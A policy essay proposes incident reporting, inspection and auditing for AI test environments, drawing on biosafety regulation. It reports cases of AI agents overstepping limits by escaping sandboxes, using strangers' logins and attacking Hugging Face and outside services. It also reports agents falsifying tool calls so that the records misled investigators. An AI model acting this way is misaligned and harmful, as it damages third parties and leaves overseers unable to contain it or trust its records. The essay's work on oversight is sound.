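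Stopping the tests on 27 June would have prevented some of the damage, because the agents did not run their own code on the package service until early on 29 June. Their activity eventually overloaded it. But a pause alone would probably not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI halted the tests on 5 July and resumed them two days later after closing the route it knew about, and the agents found another. OpenAI also needed a rule that nobody could restart the tests until someone had explained everything the agents had been doing with the service. Working that out might have uncovered the message board and the internet access the agents had in May.

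These judgements benefit from hindsight and rely on OpenAI's own account. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the outside investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

AISI responded much faster to its own alert and contained the incident within about an hour. But its staff had an easier decision, because they could see an agent acting against real people. Nobody at OpenAI knew of any harm to outsiders on 27 June, and a rule agreed in advance is most useful in that situation.

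### Pausing and resuming work

After the July disclosure, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards in smaller runs and gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

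Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. One reason was the Hugging Face incident. Another was early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune, OpenAI's policy committed it to a pause at that level.

OpenAI allowed work with Astra, and any other work related to hacking, to restart only in environments that met its strictest security requirements. Safety research had priority in moving to those environments. ExploitGym stayed disabled, and OpenAI did not automatically clear less risky hacking tests either.

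Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal hacking tests. It resumed the internal tests once it had the blocking classifier and stronger isolation, and the outside tests once it had its new rules for partners in place. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards.

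Making a restart depend on specific protections is better than setting a date, because staff then have no reason to resume before the protections work. But each company chose its own conditions and decided for itself when it had met them.

### How Canada handles laboratory reports

After an exposure, a Canadian laboratory must notify its regulator, the Public Health Agency of Canada, "without delay", using a standard online form. The agency checks the report by hand and reviews the laboratory's containment. The laboratory then explains the root causes in a second report.

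The median delay of five days in 2024 was the shortest since 2020, according to Tran and colleagues. The delay includes any time before the laboratory noticed the exposure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that laboratories were slow to fill in the form.

Laboratories report possible exposures before confirming them. Of the 185 reports they sent in 2024, 102 concerned possible exposures, 31 of which the agency later ruled out. Another 67 described incidents without exposure. The agency publishes a yearly analysis of the causes by sector, such as hospitals or universities, so other laboratories can learn from a mistake without finding out who made it.

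AI developers have no comparable system. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry for incidents and near misses in biological work that uses AI. A near miss is a failure of containment or procedure that did no harm but could have. The registry would extend existing schemes, such as the US programme that regulates the most dangerous microbes, to more organisations and to work that relies on AI. The paper also calls for automated laboratories to have stop conditions, which halt an experiment until someone has reviewed it. The registry would not cover hacking tests, but model testers could use the same design.

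Existing lists of AI incidents are a poor substitute. A list built from the news can include a near miss only if somebody has already made it public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one such list, a monitor that gathers news articles and summarises them with AI. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* covers the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

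AISI has voluntarily published an account of a near miss. A configuration error had made a test task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert, but the model did no damage and no information leaked. Several of the more serious incidents of 2026 also combined an impossible task, a persistent model and an internet connection. If testers shared reports of their near misses, they could recognise such combinations before they caused harm.

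### Which incidents the law covered

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline falls to 24 hours if the developer believes there is an imminent threat of death or injury (CalMatters, 2025). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers tampering with a model's weights, theft of the weights and loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

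At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. Whether the clause on deception applies is more debatable, because OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls in a test designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the exception for tests covers ExploitGym anyway. Nobody was injured in Anthropic's incidents either, and the law doesn't cover AISI because it is not a developer.

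New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state, but it did not cover any of these cases because it was not yet in force. Because the act resembles California's law, a similar intrusion next year might not have to be reported under it either.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when the provider learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. Anthropic had found its first three incidents by 24 July, so its report would have been due by 29 July.

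It is unclear whether either company had to meet these deadlines, because the act excludes most testing before a model reaches the market. The argument that they applied is stronger for OpenAI, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, whereas Anthropic was testing models before their release.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the state also required reports of such conduct.

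| Event | SB 53: state emergency office, 15 days | EU rules: AI Office, 5 days for a serious breach | OpenAI's proposed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents use strangers' Hugging Face logins, 26 May | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| Agents scan OpenAI's network, 27 June | No | Doubtful | No, because only OpenAI's own network was involved |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Arguable, by 25 July | Yes |
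| Anthropic's four incidents | No, because nobody was injured | Doubtful, because the models were unreleased | Yes |
| AISI's test | No | No duty on AISI | Possibly, but AISI is not a developer |

OpenAI's definition would cover the break-ins but not the clearest warning before them. A duty to report near misses should therefore include failures inside the developer's own systems. It should also have a deadline shorter than fifteen days. Fifteen days from 27 June was 12 July, the day after agents got into Hugging Face. The Canadian median of five days would have meant a report by 2 July, before OpenAI restarted its tests.

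### Openness, secrecy and blame

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion one day after discovering it, much sooner than any of these laws would have required. But voluntary disclosure is inconsistent. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that links OpenAI to another incident, in May, in which agents took over a German website. The company had not disclosed that incident. KQED notes that other developers' silence doesn't prove that their models have stayed contained.

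Developers have reasons to stay silent, including lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Harsh criticism of companies that do speak up could make them more reluctant to report. In its report on OpenAI, METR says its investigators knew that their findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their choices in drafting and redacting the report, but they stand by its conclusions. It is useful that they disclosed this pressure, which shows why the public shouldn't have to rely on investigations that a company can decline.

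California tries to encourage reporting through confidentiality. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and the emergency office sends the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year. Anonymity works well in Canada, where there are more than 1,000 licences, but it would work less well for the few companies that train leading AI models, because readers could often guess which company an entry described. Developers may therefore need protection from penalties for near misses they report promptly, with fines for those they hide.

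Some secrecy is also necessary for security. When OpenAI found the first flaw in its package service, it privately told the supplier, JFrog, so that JFrog could fix the flaw before attackers learned of it. But organisations that an agent has attacked need to know immediately. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

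Other testers need early warnings too. If Anthropic had privately warned AISI on 24 July, when it knew of the Mythos 5 package incident, AISI might have closed its internet connection before the model began attacking outsiders the next day. The warning would have needed only the model's name and a short description of what it did, not the victim's identity or the technical details of the attack. A sensible rule would require this notice within a day to affected organisations and anyone else testing the model, and a public account of the causes once the victims are secure.

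## Inspecting and auditing containment

A laboratory or an AI developer can declare a containment level without following it. Governments inspect high-containment laboratories to check that they comply. Inspectors find many faults, but they have not always got the serious ones fixed in time. No government inspects the environments where developers test AI models, although several developers have let outside researchers examine parts of their work by agreement.

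### Who inspects American laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American laboratories that hold the most dangerous microbes and toxins. CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it together, and their inspectors visit each registered laboratory at least once every three years. The program's annual reports count inspections, common departures from the rules, and the thefts, losses and releases that laboratories report.

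A "release" in those counts includes any exposure of a worker and any escape from the barrier nearest the work, such as a safety cabinet, even if the microbe never leaves the room. Most releases are therefore closer to Canada's exposure incidents than to an escape into a town. Reported losses can also mislead, because somebody may have destroyed a missing vial without recording it. Between 2004 and 2010, CDC received 88 reports of lost material but confirmed only one loss.

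GAO, the congressional auditor, concluded in 2017 that the programme lacked some elements of effective oversight. CDC and the Department of Agriculture both own laboratories that the programme regulates. They had reduced this conflict of interest by having the Department of Agriculture lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, but GAO found that they had generally acted only after outsiders raised concerns. The programme also had not formally assessed which activities were most dangerous, so its inspectors might not concentrate on them. Laboratories have also complained that inspectors apply the same rule differently.

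The health department's inspector general was less critical in two reviews from the same period. The reviews found that CDC had generally met its inspection goals and that laboratories had generally carried out the required yearly self-inspections, though CDC could have made both kinds of inspection more useful. Meeting inspection goals is weak evidence of safety, since Dugway sent out live anthrax for years while under regular inspection.

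### The drains at Pirbright

The Pirbright site in southern England housed a publicly funded animal health institute and a private vaccine company, Merial. In August 2007, cattle on a nearby farm caught foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely affects people but spreads quickly among livestock. Garbuglia and colleagues note that the strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere in the world. Vaccine makers still used it, so Pirbright was immediately suspected as the source.

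Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, could not prove how the virus got out, but they thought it most likely escaped through the drains. The institute and Merial both sent waste water through shared pipes to a final treatment plant. Some of the pipes had cracked, tree roots had grown into them, and the manholes were not sealed. Virus probably leaked into the soil, helped by heavy rain in July, and lorries from a building project probably carried contaminated mud past the first infected farm. The disease eventually reached eight farms.

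The people responsible for the site already knew it was in poor condition. A 2002 review for the institute's funder had judged its laboratories well below the standard of a modern facility. The institute, Merial and the environment ministry, Defra, had discussed the drains for several years without agreeing who would pay for new ones, and work with live virus continued in the meantime.

Defra licensed and inspected the site, but it was also a major customer of the institute. Strict enforcement would delay research Defra was paying for, and Defra would pay more if the institute passed on the cost of repairs. In 2008, after an independent review of the rules, HSE took over the inspections.

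Inspectors should also examine the systems that laboratories share, rather than each laboratory separately. The institute and the company had their own barriers, but both depended on the same drains, much as OpenAI's isolated sandboxes all depended on one package service. An inspector who checked only inside the laboratories could have approved both and missed the escape route through the drains.

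### The suspension at Fort Detrick

In July 2019, the CDC ordered the US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick (USAMRIID) to stop its work with the most dangerous microbes. The institute, where Bruce Ivins had worked, had itself halted most of this work in 2009 after finding microbes that were missing from its records. A full count that year turned up more than 9,000 unrecorded vials.

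In May 2018, flooding from a storm ruined the plant that sterilised the institute's waste water with steam. Research stopped for months, then resumed with a new chemical system that required staff to follow new procedures in the laboratories. When CDC inspected in June 2019, it found that staff did not follow these procedures consistently and that the new equipment had mechanical faults and leaks.

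CDC also found problems unrelated to the flood. Some staff had not kept up their training, and one person had repeatedly leaned into a room without a respirator while colleagues inside worked on a dead monkey. The Army reported no infections and no dangerous material outside the laboratory. Limited work restarted in November 2019, and the institute returned to full operation in March 2020.

The public versions of CDC's documents on the suspension are heavily redacted, so outsiders can't fully compare the inspectors' findings in June with those from earlier visits. But it is known that the institute had replaced one containment method with another, and that the new method was written down before everyone followed it. An inspection soon after such a change is more useful than one on a fixed date.

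CDC acted much more firmly than Defra had. It could close part of a military laboratory because the law gave it that power and because it didn't depend on the Army's research. It also acted before anyone had found harm outside the building.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate shows that somebody has checked a laboratory against a set of requirements. Accreditation is recognition that an organisation, such as the one doing the checking, is competent and impartial. Garbuglia and colleagues examined both in September 2026 and found no internationally agreed certification scheme for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories.

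ISO 35001, a 2019 international standard for managing biological risk, is considered one of the most complete of its kind. Laboratories that follow it keep a register of incidents, monitor outside contractors, and review all their procedures before taking on a new pathogen. They also watch for weak signals, such as repeated minor equipment faults, because these may come before a major failure.

Few laboratories have to follow the standard. They generally do not need certification to get a licence, and some European countries have no accredited body that can do the audits. Canada and the Philippines renew some licences every year and Australia every three years, while England, Germany and Luxembourg grant permanent ones.

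More seriously, no certification system has the authority to verify the structure of a laboratory building or examine the laboratory's activities in detail. A certificate for good management might therefore have done little about Pirbright's pipes. Garbuglia and colleagues favour an independent auditing body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would have engineers as well as biologists, and could inspect buildings and work and check whether there is enough money for maintenance. Audits don't usually check maintenance funding, but at Pirbright this would have directly examined the cause of the dispute.

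### Outsiders at the AI companies

METR began examining risks inside AI companies before the summer's incidents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risk from misaligned agents that companies use for their own work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

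The assessment period ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's January incident had already happened, but the company didn't yet know about it and so could not have told METR. An outside assessment that relies on what a company knows about itself will miss problems the company hasn't found.

The investigation at OpenAI in the summer went much deeper, but it covered only the agents' behaviour and was not an audit of OpenAI's containment. METR, working with a researcher from Redwood, agreed to answer seven questions about which models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, what they did and why. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how OpenAI had handled its own investigation, and whether its planned repairs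 were adequate.

OpenAI first planned for two days on site. It supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last planned day. METR asked for more data, but OpenAI preferred to continue with what it had provided because collecting the rest would take much longer.

On a second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking messages at random from the board and looking for their authors in the transcripts. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could match only three to an author. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, and the results indicated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The company then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board.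 With this set, they could trace almost every message they sampled.

The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published an account of the attack without knowing that some of the records were false.

METR spent six days on site but still depended on OpenAI for evidence. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts. METR judged that the redactions were not important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

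On 9 September, Anthropic announced an agreement with broader terms, under which METR would investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents over eight weeks, with a possible extension. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic staff may share confidential information with it. If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. No findings appear to have been published by early December.

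Preparing for METR had already exposed the fourth incident. People often find their own mistakes when they have to show their records to someone else.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the six-person team has company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

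| Examination | What outsiders could examine | Limits | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' internal agents, February–March | Leading internal models and their reasoning | One-month window | None important unless noted |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, July–August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, staff | OpenAI's choice of period; seven agreed questions | None important unless noted |
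| Anthropic's August Risk Report, published in October | The internal version of the report | No wider access; Anthropic could veto publication | None |
| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research, published in November | Extensive internal evidence | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Anthropic's four incidents, from September | Transcripts and staff | Eight weeks, extendable | No findings public yet |

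The two completed examinations of Anthropic had opposite weaknesses. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own report. They could therefore judge its arguments but could not check most of the facts behind them.

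METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could publish far less of what it saw. It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement about it.

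### Disputes over independence

METR and Redwood called the OpenAI exercise "an excellent precedent". Some readers thought it set a bad precedent because, they said, OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while choosing what the investigators could study. They wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after a sufficiently serious incident.

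The objection to the terms is fair, since they excluded the subjects most likely to embarrass OpenAI, but it is less convincing as a reason to refuse them. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents were thinking. The investigators also obtained more transcripts by showing that the first selection was inadequate. METR published the list of excluded subjects, so readers can see that its report is not a general clearance.

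Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

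Anthropic agrees that evaluators need to be independent, and one of its conditions is that they hold no equity in the company. This rules out an obvious conflict, but evaluators may still have friends at the company or hope to be invited back. METR discloses its ties and the redactions, which helps readers account for such pressures but can't remove them.

Gyges is right that a bank supervisor is a poor comparison. CDC could suspend USAMRIID's work against the Army's wishes, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Six people with good access may still learn more than a regulator with legal powers and little expertise. An effective system would need both METR's access and CDC's authority, and different organisations could provide them. Governments would also have to avoid repeating Defra's mistake. AISI investigated its own July test, so if it became Britain's inspector of test environments,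 somebody else would need to inspect AISI's.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can yet audit AI companies for the risk of losing control of their models. Cotra took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI but writes here in a personal capacity. She says companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned in training how to do well on the existing tests.

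Containment is easier to audit than a model's intentions. An outsider can determine whether a sandbox can connect to the internet or whether two agents share a login. It is much less certain how long the sandbox would hold against a more capable model, and Cotra's objection still applies to that question. An audit should therefore report separately on whether the barriers exist and whether they are strong enough.

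### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor of the four proposed containment levels would first choose which runs to examine. The developer should not make this choice, as OpenAI's first selection of transcripts showed. The auditor could draw a random sample from records that the test team doesn't control, such as bills for computing time. A run that appears in the bills but not in the register of tests is itself an important finding.

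For each run, the auditor would compare the paperwork with the environment itself. The table is likewise only a proposal.

| Subject | Records to request | The auditor's own test | Evidence that the level is only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of level | The count of features and the date of the decision | Recount the features from the run's settings | The team chose the level after the run began, or kept many runs just below a threshold |
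| Barriers | The certificate for that exact configuration | Try to reach the internet, directly and through every permitted service | The certificate is older than the last change |
| Separation between agents | Lists of shared services and logins | Leave a harmless file in one sandbox and look for it from another | The file is visible, or nobody can produce the lists |
| Monitoring | All alerts, with the response to each | Touch a decoy without warning the staff on duty | No alarm sounds, or staff dismiss it without giving a reason |
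| Power to stop | The on-call rota and a history of pauses | Ask the person on duty to stop a harmless run | That person needs permission from the test team |
| Records | Transcripts and network logs | Trace random network connections back to an agent's actions, and the reverse | Many connections have no matching action |
| Exceptions | Every request for a lower level, including refusals | Interview the approvers separately | The approver needs the results, or has never refused |
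| Near misses | Reports and the changes that followed | Ask junior staff what has gone wrong recently | The staff describe failures that the register omits |

The surprise tests are the hardest to prepare for, because a developer can rewrite its procedures the week before a visit but can't rehearse for an alarm it doesn't expect. The auditor should use a harmless run for these tests and agree on the general method with a senior person in advance, so that responders don't mistake the drill for a real outside attack.

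An auditor can learn more from a developer's alert log than from its policy. OpenAI's entry for 27 June alone would have shown that nobody was enforcing the containment. If a developer runs thousands of difficult tests and logs no near misses, it probably either isn't looking for them or has staff who are afraid to report them.

Auditors should look for openings rather than breaches, because openings are far more common. If 5% of a developer's environments have a way out, checking 20 at random gives a 64% chance of finding at least one opening, and checking 59 gives a 95% chance. At the breach rate in Anthropic's first search, an auditor would have to read about 70,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding a breach, and would learn of the fault only after it had done harm. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault, so in practice an auditor would have to check more environments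 or transcripts for the same chance.

The American three-year cycle would be much too slow for model tests, because OpenAI's agents got online through the rebuilt package service about two days after it came back into use. For Level 4 environments, an outside auditor could check each new design before its first use, then make unannounced visits and return after any major change. The developer's own staff would still have to do the checks before each batch. Small evaluators could share an audited environment and its cost, but a fault in it would then affect all of them.

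The auditor also needs the right to publish. An audit of containment should require fewer redactions than METR's study of research speed, because the useful results reveal little about how a company trains its models. An auditor could publish how many environments it examined, how many had a way out, how long staff took to stop a drill and how many faults found at the last visit remain. It could withhold the technical details of a way out until the developer has closed it. If it is still open at the next visit, the auditor should be able to report it to an authority that can suspend the tests.
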